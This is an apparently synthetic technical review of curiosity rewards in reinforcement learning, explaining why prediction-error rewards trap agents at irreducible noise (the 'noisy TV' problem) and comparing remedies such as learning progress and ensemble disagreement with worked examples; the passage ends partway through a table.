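# Separating learnable novelty from irreducible noise in curiosity rewards

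## Why rewarding prediction error traps an agent at noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as an image of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting less. A reward that comes from the task itself, such as a game score or a point for reaching a goal, is called an extrinsic reward.

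Extrinsic rewards are often too rare to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave it a single point for reaching the room farthest from its start. With only that point to learn from, the agent never found the goal in any trial. An agent that has never scored has no evidence about which of its actions were any good. One way out is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, write the usual combination as

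total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

where the number β sets how much exploration counts against the task. When Burda and colleagues tried the combination on five Atari games with rare rewards, they set β to 0.01 without tuning it, and scores improved in four of the five. Other experiments drop the extrinsic reward altogether, to see what exploration does by itself.

The intrinsic reward at issue here is prediction error. The agent trains a world model, a predictor f that takes the current observation s and action a and outputs a guess at the next observation s′. The prediction-error reward is the size of the miss:

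intrinsic reward = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

If the world model outputs probabilities, the reward can instead be surprisal, −log p(s′ | s, a), which is large when the model gave the next state a low probability. For a Gaussian prediction with fixed variance, the two rewards are the same up to constants. The reasoning behind both is that a model predicts badly where it has little data, so a large error marks a place the agent has rarely visited. As the agent revisits that place, the model improves, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

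Rewarding prediction error works well in many environments. Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version of the agent collected more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although no agent saw the score during training. Another version reached 11 different levels in *Super Mario Bros.* The agents also learned to avoid dying without any penalty for death, because dying sends the player back to the start of the game, which the model can already predict. In a few games, though, curious agents did worse than random ones.

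### What the error consists of

Rewarding prediction error assumes that a large error means the agent has something left to learn. This is true when the error comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to a lack of data or training and shrinks with more experience. But the reward also adds in error from aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to randomness in the environment and which no amount of experience reduces.

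For squared error, the sum has an exact form. Let m be the true average of the next observation, given the current state and action, and let ŝ be the model's prediction. The prediction depends on the data the model happened to train on, so the averages below, written E[ ], run over possible training histories as well as over possible outcomes. Mavor-Parker and colleagues take the following identity from the literature on active learning, the study of which data a learner should collect:

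E[(s′ − ŝ)²] = E[(s′ − m)²] + (E[ŝ] − m)² + E[(ŝ − E[ŝ])²]

total error = noise + squared bias + variance

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much predictions scatter across training histories. The cross terms vanish because the next outcome's deviation from its own average is independent of the data the model saw earlier. The noise term does not contain ŝ, so nothing the model learns can change that term. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that an agent should seek out large variance, but that this is difficult because it can observe only the total on the left. Their focus on variance is slightly narrow, since bias from too little training also fades with practice, although bias from a model too simple for its environment does not.

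Surprisal splits in a similar way. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, consider an idealised world model that does exact Bayesian inference. Call everything the agent has seen so far h, and the unknown facts that govern the environment θ. The model keeps a probability for every candidate θ and averages their predictions accordingly. For such a model they prove that

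E[−log p(s′ | h)] = I(s′; θ | h) + H(s′ | h, θ)

expected surprisal = information gain + aleatoric entropy

Information gain measures, in bits, how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about θ, which describes how the environment works. The formula uses its expected value. Aleatoric entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew θ. The average surprisal of a correct probabilistic forecast equals the entropy of the outcome, which is the sum of expected information gain and aleatoric entropy. As evidence accumulates and the agent becomes certain of θ, expected information gain falls to zero, but aleatoric entropy does not shrink.

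Suppose an agent watches a display that shows either +1 or −1, and considers it equally likely that the display follows a fair coin or is stuck at +1. The expected surprisal of the next reading is about 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 bits are information gain and 0.5 bits are aleatoric entropy. If a −1 appears, the agent knows that the display follows a fair coin and can learn nothing more from later readings. But each later reading has 1 bit of surprisal, so the expected reward is higher than it was when the agent still had something to learn.

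The conclusion holds even though real neural networks are not exact Bayesian reasoners. Burda and colleagues had made the same point informally in 2018. Even with a perfect world model, an agent's expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so an agent that maximises this reward will seek the transitions with the highest entropy.

### Two rooms

Suppose an agent can visit two rooms, each displaying a number. Room A always shows 2. Room B shows +1 or −1 by the flip of a fair coin. The world model starts with a prediction of 0 in both rooms. In room A, its prediction moves halfway towards 2 on each visit. In room B, its prediction stays at 0, which is the best possible prediction because it is the average of the two outcomes.

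| Visit | Prediction in A | Reward in A (squared error) | Prediction in B | Reward in B (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's first visit to room A, where there is something to learn, gives four times as much reward as a visit to the coin in room B. The second visit to room A gives the same reward as the coin, and every visit from the third on gives less. Even over infinitely many visits, the total reward from room A is only 4 + 1 + 0.25 + … ≈ 5.33, which the agent can exceed with six visits to room B.

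In the first decomposition, room A's error is all bias that training removes, and room B's error is all noise, with a value of 1. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) define the noise floor as the average error that remains once the model has learned all it can about a transition. This floor is 0 in room A and 1 in room B. A prediction-error reward traps the agent in room B because the reward never falls below the floor.

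The example understates the problem with the prediction-error reward, because it assumes the model makes the best prediction in room B, 0, from the start. If the model instead moved its prediction halfway towards each outcome, as it does in room A, its predictions would vary around 0 with a variance that settles at 1/3, and the average reward in room B would rise from 1 towards 4/3.

### From boredom to the remote control

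Researchers have known about the trap for almost as long as they have known about the reward. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) rewarded a controller (the part of the system that chooses actions) in proportion to the error of its world model. One part of the network learned to forecast that error, and the controller learned action sequences that raised the forecast. Once the model could predict a situation accurately, the reward for it disappeared, which is the boredom in the title.

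In a follow-up within the year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) observed that in a random environment such a controller will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable" and collect reward there, although nobody can expect the model to improve. The paper proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) described the original scheme as resting on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with a high error is about to get better.

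The noisy TV problem is named after a screen full of static, which provides endless unpredictable observations but nothing to learn. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes two extremes, an agent in front of such a screen and an agent that always stays in the dark. The first agent's history cannot be compressed, the second's has nothing in it, and neither is interesting. Schmidhuber (2010) gives an earlier version of the two rooms above, in which red boxes contain patterns that an agent can learn and blue boxes contain white noise. A good curiosity reward should teach the agent to open the next red box.

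Prediction error returned to prominence in 2017 with *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, which used a different defence against noise. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so an agent that predicts pixels will stay curious about the leaves forever. They knew of Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement in prediction but saw no computationally feasible way to measure it, so they kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the model has to predict.

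Their method trains three things together. An encoder φ turns each observation into a short list of numbers, its features. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive observations, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model, which plays the part of the world model, predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action. The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error in this feature space:

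intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction and η a scaling factor. Everything depends on how the encoder learns. It has to keep whatever helps the inverse model identify the action, and it has no incentive to keep anything else. Moving leaves reveal nothing about what the agent just did, so they should drop out of the features, and the error they cause should drop out of the reward. Bhaskara and Wang class the method as the original prediction-error reward in another feature space, which is fair: the noise floor is still in the reward, and the hope is that the features have pushed it to zero.

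Inverse-dynamics features did protect the agent from one kind of noise. Pathak and colleagues used a navigation task built on the game *Doom*, in which the agent must find a vest about 270 steps from its start by a good route. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view with a fixed patch of white noise, the agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels had solved the task without noise but did much worse with it.

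A year later, Burda and colleagues tested a case that this defence does not cover. They had not seen agents get stuck in their experiments on games, so they returned to the nine-room maze and deliberately created the trap. The agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it received one point at the goal plus the prediction-error reward. With both rewards, it typically learned to reach the goal every time in the plain maze. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. They tested two agents, one with inverse-dynamics features and one with random features, which are the output of an untrained network with fixed weights.

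Burda and colleagues report that the television "drastically slows down learning" for both agents. Some long runs did end with the agent reaching the goal consistently, so the trap in this experiment was not always permanent. The extrinsic reward may have helped by drawing the agent away from the television once it had found the goal. The evidence is limited to one maze and, by the study's standard practice, three runs per curve. It does show that a defence that had passed a test with 40% of the screen in static could fail against a single television.

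### Why the remote control defeats the filter

The coin in room B flips regardless of what the agent does. To tell whether the agent has changed rooms, the inverse model must distinguish 2 from ±1, but it doesn't need the sign, so the encoder can discard it. If it does, the coin flips produce no reward and the filter works.

Now suppose the agent has a button, and the display holds its number until the agent presses it, when the coin flips again. If the reading goes from +1 to −1, the agent must have pressed. The sign is now evidence about the action, so the inverse model needs it. Because the encoder processes each observation separately, it cannot record that the number changed and has to record the sign in both observations. The forward model must then predict the sign after a press, which is a coin flip. Waiting produces no prediction error and earns no reward, while pressing earns the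 full noise floor every time, so the agent learns to press.

The same argument applies to the television. Inverse-dynamics features filter out what the agent cannot influence, but an agent with a remote control can influence the screen, so the features retain it even though the agent cannot predict what will appear. The filter works as well as it does because what an agent can control is usually also predictable, but only predictability matters for learning. Random features don't solve the problem either, because they were not selected to exclude anything.

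The filter can also leave out information that matters. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover things the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. Their training objective does not guarantee this. Burda and colleagues point out that features learned from the agent's own actions may omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect.

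### Kinds of noise

"Robust to noise" can therefore mean different things, depending on where the noise appears and what triggers it. Static that is always in view adds the same expected error to every step, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place or action to another, but it makes useful differences in reward harder to detect. A constant bonus per step also makes long episodes more attractive than short ones; Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough for a high score in the game *Breakout*. Noise confined to one place, like the coin in room B, is worse because the agent can go there and stay. Action-triggered noise, which appears only when the agent takes a certain action, is even worse for any method that uses the agent's influence to decide what is relevant.

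Whether the noise repeats also matters. Suppose a television has eight channels and the remote picks one at random, with equal odds. Every press yields 3 bits of surprisal, so a prediction-error reward never fades. But the agent soon sees all eight pictures, so a reward for unfamiliar observations, based for instance on counting how often each has occurred, will fade. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents rewarded by counts reliably escaped noisy TVs in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. As Pathak and colleagues note, however, a screen of static makes every state novel, and counts then fail along with prediction errors. A television with a few channels is therefore an easier test of a remedy than static.

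The noise doesn't have to be truly random. Burda and colleagues list a poor learning algorithm, too limited a class of models, and an incomplete view of the environment as other causes of the same behaviour. A pattern the agent's model will never learn keeps producing prediction error, so it rewards the agent as steadily as coin flips would.

Five remedies are meant to remove the noise floor from the reward or avoid measuring it. Learning progress rewards the fall in the world model's prediction error as it trains, so an error that never falls produces no reward. Ensemble disagreement trains several world models on the same task and rewards the variance among their predictions, which are expected to settle on the same average for a coin flip. Random network distillation (RND) rewards the error of a network trained to copy a fixed random network's output on the current observation, instead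 of predicting the future. Bayesian information gain keeps the first term of the surprisal decomposition and discards the second. The most direct remedy estimates the noise in each transition and subtracts it from the prediction error.

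## Rewarding learning progress

An agent explores to improve its world model, so its reward could be that improvement. Watching noise doesn't improve the model, however long the agent watches, so the agent should get no reward for it. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, wrote that babies and scientists lose interest in what they can predict and in things "predicted to remain unpredictable despite some effort", and that a curious robot can do the same. On this view, the reward depends on whether the error shrinks, not on how large it is.

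The main attraction of learning progress is arithmetical. Write e₀ for the expected error in some place before the first visit, e₁ for the expected error after it, and so on. The rewards then add up to

(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − eₙ) = e₀ − eₙ

A squared error can't fall below zero, so without discounting the agent can collect at most e₀ in total from one place. Room A can yield at most 4, and a coin whose expected error starts at its noise floor can yield nothing. The argument works only if each e is an expected error, but an agent sees only single outcomes.

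### Which observation to measure on

The cheapest measurement uses one observation twice. The agent records its error, trains on the observation, and checks how much the error on that same observation has fallen. Bhaskara and Wang write this one-step reward as

reward = e(s, a | θₜ) − e(s, a | θₜ₊₁)

where θₜ is the world model before the training step, θₜ₊₁ is the model after it, and both errors refer to the same outcome.

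The same calculation rewards the agent for watching the coin flip in room B. The model predicts 0 and the coin shows +1, so the squared error is 1. If the model moves halfway towards each outcome, as it does in room A, its prediction becomes 0.5 and the error on the +1 falls to 0.25. The agent's reward is the difference, 0.75.

On a fresh flip, the updated model's error is 0.25 if the coin shows +1 again and 1.5² = 2.25 if it shows −1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected error has risen to 1.25 and the true progress is −0.25. The model got worse because the training step moved it away from the best possible prediction, which it was already making.

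| Visit | Progress in A (either measure) | Expected progress in B, same flip | Expected progress in B, fresh flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | −0.004 |

When the reward is computed on the same flip, the reward for noise climbs towards 1 per visit and stays there, exceeding the reward in room A by the second visit. When it is computed on a fresh flip, the reward for noise is slightly negative at first and then goes to zero, as the argument for rewarding learning progress requires.

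The general formula is worse news for the cheap version. If the model moves a fraction α of the way towards each outcome, the remaining miss is (1 − α) times the old one, so

same-sample progress = α(2 − α) × squared error

With a fixed α, this reward is the prediction-error reward multiplied by a constant, so it ranks places the same way and leads to the same trap. A small α doesn't help, because it scales down the reward for learnable things equally. An α that shrinks with each visit to a place does help. If the prediction is the running average of past outcomes, α is 1/n on the nth visit, and the reward from the coin drops to about 2% of the error by visit 100.

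Bhaskara and Wang expect one-step progress to be smaller on noisy transitions and to fade there as training proceeds. In this example, the fading requires the shrinking step. Elmoznino and colleagues define learning progress on the observation just seen and write that it assigns zero reward to pure noise. This is true of an exact Bayesian learner that is already certain how its environment works, because no observation changes its beliefs, but a network that takes a gradient step on every observation does change. Elmoznino and colleagues also describe an alternative by Azar and colleagues (2019), which measures improvement on a later transition.

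### Three ways to compare old errors with new ones

The original 1991 proposal was already more careful than the one-step formula. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber added a confidence module, a second predictor that receives the same input as the world model and learns to output the world model's expected error. The reward is the change in the confidence module's output when it trains on the latest error. In the simplest case, the module stores one number c for each situation and moves it a fraction κ of the way towards each new error e:

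reward = c − [c + κ(e − c)] = κ(c − e)

The reward is therefore the agent's expected error minus its actual error, times a constant. The world model makes each prediction before it trains on the outcome, so training on that outcome never lowers e. In room B, c settles at the average error and the reward averages zero. In room A, once c has caught up with the errors, it lags behind them as they fall, so the reward is positive. If c begins at 0, the reward is negative in every new place while c rises.

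Schmidhuber tested the idea on an agent in a world of 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others deterministic. The agent chose its actions by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The world model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. The paper gives only this upper figure and leaves the details to a technical report. A plausible explanation is that random search kept visiting states where the model could not improve.

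A robot's sensors never produce exactly the same reading twice, so it has to decide which past errors are comparable with the present one. If it compares them all in order of time, it can be rewarded without learning anything. For example, when it moves from room B, where its error is about 1, to room A, which it has fully learned, its error drops to 0 and it would earn a reward. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, identified this flaw in earlier progress-driven robots. They also criticised Schmidhuber's formula because it compares the learner just before and just after a single experience, so chance can distort the result.

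Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within regions of similar situations. It starts with one region that covers all combinations of sensor readings and actions. When a region has collected too many examples, the algorithm splits it in two along one dimension, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes on each side as uniform as possible. Each region has its own predictor, called an expert, and its own list of past errors. Progress in a region is

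progress = mean error 15 visits ago − mean error now

where each mean smooths over about 25 errors, and only visits to that region count. The robot lists possible actions, finds the region each would fall in, and usually picks the action whose region has shown the most progress. Typically 35% of its actions are random.

In the main simulation, a two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy and tried to predict how far away the toy would be. The robot controlled its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound. One band of pitches made the toy move randomly, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's own driving. The robot began by using all three bands, concentrated on the easy jumping toy after about 250 steps, and later shifted to the stationary toy. It rarely chose the random band after the first phase. Over 100 repetitions, it finished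 learning the stationary-toy case about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, and with a slightly lower final error.

The environment suited the method because pitch alone separated noise from learnable behaviour. The algorithm's first split, along the pitch dimension, separated the easy jumping band from the other two, and a later split separated the random band from the stationary-toy band. With camera images, splitting on a single pixel would not separate a television from a corridor as cleanly.

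Oudeyer and colleagues also put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a play mat with toys it could bite or bash. It tended to start with simple head movements and progress to biting and bashing. In all 200 simulated runs, the robot reached a period of regularly biting the right toy, and in 78% it reached one of regularly bashing the right toy, although nobody had programmed either goal. The complete expected sequence appeared in only 34% of runs.

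Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, replaced regions with a second copy of the world model. They begin with the ideal reward, which is the fall in error across everything the agent is supposed to learn to predict. The agent can't compute this, because it doesn't know in advance what it will meet. Their substitute makes two approximations: it measures the error only on the current transition, and it takes past improvement as a guide to future improvement. The reward compares an old model with the current one:

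reward = error(θ_old) − error(θ_new)

The obvious choice for θ_old is the model as it stood δ updates ago, which they call δ-Progress. If δ is small, the two models are nearly identical, and the agent may give up on a hard transition too soon. A large δ means storing δ copies of the network, and Kim and colleagues found more than three impractical. Their γ-Progress keeps only one old model, which slowly follows the new one:

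θ_old ← γ θ_old + (1 − γ) θ_new, with γ = 0.9995

In room A, the new model predicts 2 almost at once, but the old model lags behind, and its error takes about 700 updates to fall by half. The agent therefore keeps receiving reward for something it has already learned. A long lag has this drawback, but it also lets the agent be rewarded for material it learns more slowly. In room B, the old model is an average of many past models, so its prediction stays near 0 and its expected error near 1. The new model's prediction keeps fluctuating, which raises its expected error to 4/3. The reward is about −1/3, so the averaging makes noise slightly unattractive to the agent.

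Kim and colleagues placed an agent at the centre of a simulated room, where it could only turn and look. Spheres occupied the four quadrants. In the "Mixture" world, one was still, one moved back and forth, one moved randomly, and one followed an animate pattern such as chasing or playing peekaboo. In the "Noise" world, three moved randomly and one was animate. The table gives the final accuracy of each agent's world model, averaged over eight animate behaviours. Accuracy is the inverse of the model's error, divided by the same figure for an agent that turned at random.

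| Reward | Mixture world | Noise world |
|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 |
| δ-Progress (δ = 1) | 2.2 | 2.46 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The prediction-error agent fixated on the random spheres with all eight behaviours. Neither progress reward led to fixation, but with δ-Progress the agent was indifferent in seven of the eight cases, paying the animate sphere about as much attention as an agent turning at random. For the agent to prefer the animate sphere, the old model also had to be old enough for progress to show.

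The exact multiples are less reliable. The standard errors on the γ-Progress scores are 3.57 and 5.29, the performance curves use the best five of ten runs, and the agent received the spheres' positions directly instead of images.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 382 people chose freely among four guessing games, one of them random. Models with a learning-progress term fitted their choices best. Yet the people told to learn as much as possible spent about 37% of their time on the random game, more than on any other.

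Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their method Learning Progress Monitoring. Instead of storing an old world model, it trains a second network to remember how large the old model's errors were. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes action a after observation o, receives the next observation o′, and computes the log error of the world model f:
   ε = log(‖o′ − f(o, a)‖² / d), where d is the number of values in the observation.
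2. It saves the transition in a replay buffer, a store of past experience for training f. It also saves o, a and ε in a separate queue of fixed length, from which the oldest entries drop out.
3. The error network g, trained on earlier entries in the queue, predicts the log error for o and a. The intrinsic reward is
   r = g(o, a) − ε.
   Until the queue is full, the reward is zero.
4. The agent adds β × r to the extrinsic reward and updates its policy.
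5. Every N steps, f trains on the replay buffer and g trains on the queue.

The timing in step 5 makes r a measure of progress. The errors in the queue date from before f's latest training, so g reflects the previous model's errors, while ε comes from the current model. Both concern outcomes on which the model had not yet trained, so the method avoids the same-sample flaw. Apart from the logarithm and the scaling, g(o, a) − ε is the c − e of Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) similarly say in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* that the method refines the estimate of a difference in error without changing the quantity it estimates.

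With the logarithm, measured progress can be positive even when the expected squared error rises. If the model starts again in room B with a prediction of 0, its log error is log 1 = 0. After a half step, the expected log error on a fresh flip is (log 0.25 + log 2.25)/2 ≈ −0.29, so progress is +0.29, although the expected squared error has risen from 1 to 1.25. The logarithm gives a near hit more weight than a bad miss, so a model whose predictions jump around can score better than one that stays at the average. The effect is temporary, because once the pattern of errors stops changing, g learns its average and the expected reward is zero.

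In room A, the squared error falls to a quarter on each visit, from 4 to 1 to 0.25 and so on, so the log error falls by log 4 ≈ 1.39 every time. An agent with an up-to-date g would therefore earn as much for the tenth visit as for the first, and because a logarithm has no lower limit, the total reward from one place is no longer capped. Real networks stop improving at some small error, which ends the reward, and in Hou and colleagues' test on handwritten digits the reward did fade to zero. But the reward depends on proportional improvement, so the last small reductions in error can count as much as the first large ones.

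### What the theorems prove

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (ICLR 2026) proves a weaker result than its abstract claims. The abstract calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that more reward always indicates that the agent has learned more.

They define information gain as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, from the agent's beliefs about the model parameters θ before seeing a dataset D to its beliefs afterwards. They also assume that the probability of the data depends on θ only through the model's mean squared error:

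log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant, with c > 0

For n independent observations with Gaussian noise whose variance is itself MSE(θ), c is n/2. The theoretical reward is

r = E[log MSE(θ)] − log MSE(θ_D)

where the average runs over the beliefs held before the data, and θ_D is a parameter setting that fits the data at least as well as the updated beliefs do on average. Hou and colleagues recommend the maximum-likelihood setting, which fits the data best of all.

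Under Theorem 4.1, r is at least 1/c times the information gain, and r is zero whenever the information gain is zero. If different parameters give different errors, the information gain is also zero whenever r is zero. The proof of the inequality uses the assumption to write c × r as log p(D | θ_D) minus the prior average of log p(D | θ). The first term is at least the average of log p(D | θ) under the updated beliefs, because of how θ_D is chosen, and the prior average is at most log p(D), by Jensen's inequality. So c × r is at least the average under the updated beliefs minus log p(D), which is the information gain.

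Keeping the terms that the proof discards gives an exact equation:

c × r = information gain + reverse divergence + fit bonus

The reverse divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. The fit bonus is how much better θ_D fits the data than the updated beliefs do on average. Both are always at least zero, and either can be large when information gain is small.

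Even under the theorem's assumptions, a larger information gain can come with a smaller reward. Suppose the agent considers eight parameter settings equally likely. Dataset X fits four of them equally well and makes the other four less likely by a factor of e¹⁰. This effectively rules out half the settings, so the information gain is almost exactly 1 bit, and the reward is 5/c. Dataset Y, with the same number of observations, favours a single setting over each of the other seven by a factor of e⁵. After Y, the agent is about 95% sure of that setting and has gained 2.6 bits, but the reward is only 4.4/c.

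The inequality still guarantees that a small reward means a small information gain, so an agent that leaves a place because the reward has become small misses little that it could have learned from the latest data. But robustness to noise requires the converse, that a small information gain means a small reward, and the theorem guarantees this only when the gain is exactly zero.

Theorem 4.2 is meant to show that the error network is necessary. It compares r with a pointwise reward that uses one earlier parameter setting θ instead of an average. According to the theorem, the pointwise reward can be negative while information gain is positive. The proof uses a θ that fits the data better than θ_D, but no such θ exists if θ_D is the maximum-likelihood setting, as recommended. The pointwise reward is then never negative. A weaker argument still holds, because a single earlier model may happen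 to fit as well as θ_D, which makes the reward zero even though the agent's beliefs have changed.

Another limitation is that the theorems analyse a different reward from the one the agent receives. They average over parameters drawn from the agent's prior beliefs, while g averages over the errors of a few recent models. More seriously, θ_D in the theorems is fitted to the same data on which its error is measured. The algorithm avoids this same-sample progress by computing ε before training. The case for the algorithm therefore rests on its experiments, where it did well in mazes and Atari games with injected noise.

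### Noise, forgetting and late starts

A reward can be hard to use even if it averages zero on noise. *Subjective functions* (2025) identifies noise in sensory prediction errors as the main challenge for learning progress. In room B, once the half-step model has settled, a single squared error has a mean of 4/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, while the true progress on the fourth visit to room A is only 0.05. An agent that compares single errors would therefore need many visits to tell the rooms apart.

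The usual way to reduce noise in the errors is to average them, as the smoothed error lists, the lagging model and the error network all do. Averaging 25 errors cuts the spread to about a fifth or less, but the average then includes old errors, so the agent is slow to detect that progress has begun or ended. Another approach avoids noisy high-dimensional errors altogether by measuring competence progress, which is improvement at a task rather than at predicting sensor readings. This requires the agent to have tasks to practise.

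Forgetting causes a different problem, because neural networks often lose old skills while they train on new material. Suppose that each time the agent leaves room A, training elsewhere moves the model's prediction there from 2 back to 1. When the agent returns, one half step cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, and one-step progress gives a reward of 0.75. The agent can repeat the trip forever, earning rewards for relearning the same fact. The cap on total reward fails because the reward doesn't subtract the progress lost while the agent is away. Bhaskara and Wang object more generally that a reward computed only on the current transition gives the agent no reason to protect what its model has learned.

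Oudeyer and colleagues used a separate expert for each region partly because training one expert can't damage another. This works as long as the regions are sensible, but the experts lose some ability to share knowledge. A memory of past errors also helps. If the agent returned to a region where its predictions had worsened, Schmidhuber's confidence module would register the higher error and impose a penalty before any new reward.

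But a penalty drives the agent away from a place where its model needs repair. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the signed formula may be suboptimal and propose taking the absolute value, so that a change in either direction attracts the agent. In room B, the difference between expected and actual error averages zero, but its absolute value averages about 1. Unless the agent averages its errors before taking the absolute value, it is again rewarded for watching noise, as in the noisy TV problem.

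Learnable material is hardest to distinguish from noise when progress on it starts late. Blad and colleagues point out that a network's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop abruptly, and that it can rise briefly before it falls. During the flat stretch, a progress reward is the same for this material as for noise. The extreme case is a pseudorandom sequence, which follows a rule but allows almost no partial progress towards learning it.

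One answer is that the agent should learn easy things first and return to harder ones later. In the toy simulation, the stationary-toy sounds at first shared a region with the random ones, and error there was rising while the robot concentrated elsewhere. Random actions supplied examples that led the algorithm to split the region and find progress in one part of it. This works only if the agent visits such regions often enough by chance, which is a stronger assumption in a large maze than in a room with one toy. A longer lag, as in γ-Progress, helps detect slow improvement but can't detect improvement that hasn't begun.

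Blad and colleagues propose to look inside the network instead. Their reward compares the gradient from the current sample, which is the direction in which training on it would change the parameters, with the momentum, a running average of earlier gradients:

reward = (1/√d) × Σ |gradientᵢ × momentumᵢ / scaleᵢ|

The sum runs over the network's d parameters, and the scale stops parameters with large gradients from dominating. Noise pushes the parameters in inconsistent directions, so its pushes cancel in the momentum, while a learnable pattern keeps pushing the same way. In 1991, Schmidhuber sketched a related idea in which a network learns the expected change in the world model's output, and the absolute value of that expected change is the reward. In room B, the half steps of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero before the absolute value is taken.

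In Blad and colleagues' experiments with randomly relabelled images, the new reward led to nearly equal sampling of tasks with 0% to 75% label noise, whereas prediction error favoured the noisiest. In four MiniGrid navigation tasks, it restored exploration that a prediction-error agent had lost because of unpredictable observations. However, it has not solved the problem of the late start. On fully learnable images, it favoured the groups whose error was falling fastest, postponed the slow ones, and did not speed up learning compared with uniform sampling. By design, it also gives low priority to samples whose gradients do not yet agree, including hard material that still looks like noise.

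## Rewarding disagreement among an ensemble of models

A learning-progress reward compares errors made at different times, and every error on a coin flip depends partly on how the coin landed. Ensemble disagreement instead rewards the spread of several models' predictions, which can be computed without measuring errors. In an unfamiliar place, the predictions differ because they depend mostly on each model's random initial weights. After many flips of the coin in room B, every model predicts 0, so the reward falls to zero even though each flip still differs from the prediction.

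Squared prediction error can be split into noise, squared bias and variance. The disagreement reward estimates only the variance, treating each model as the result of one possible training history. It excludes noise because it is calculated without the observed outcome. It also excludes squared bias, so the agent gets no reward for an error that all the models share.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, took the idea from active learning, where a method called query by committee selects the examples on which a set of models disagrees most. For K models f₁ to f_K with average prediction f̄, the reward is the variance

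reward = (1/K) × Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

The algorithm uses five models and works as follows:

1. The agent turns its observation into features and takes an action.
2. Each model predicts the features of the next observation, and the variance of the five predictions is the reward.
3. After a stretch of experience, each model trains on its own bootstrap sample, a set of transitions drawn at random with replacement from those the agent has collected.
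4. The policy trains on the rewards with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the cycle repeats.

The reward must be the variance of the models' predictions, not of their errors. If the truth is 2 and two models predict 1 and 3, both have an error of 1, so the variance of the errors is zero even though the models disagree. When Pathak and colleagues rewarded the variance of the errors instead, exploration in Atari games was much worse.

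The formula does not contain the next observation s′, so the agent can compute the reward for an action before taking it. The reward is also differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in its action would change the disagreement and adjust its policy directly to increase it. Prediction error doesn't allow this because it depends on s′, which the environment produces by rules the agent doesn't know. The agent must instead find out by trial and error which actions raise the reward. The direct method is less suited to long horizons, because looking several steps ahead means feeding the models their own predictions. Pathak and colleagues tested it only on tasks with short horizons.

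### How long the coin stays attractive

Suppose each model predicts the average of its own n coin flips. This average has a variance of 1/n, so the expected disagreement about the coin is about 1/n. In room A, suppose the models' first predictions have a variance of 1 and each prediction moves halfway towards 2 on every visit. This halves the distances between the predictions, so the disagreement falls to a quarter of its previous value with each visit.

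| Earlier visits | Disagreement in A | Disagreement in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
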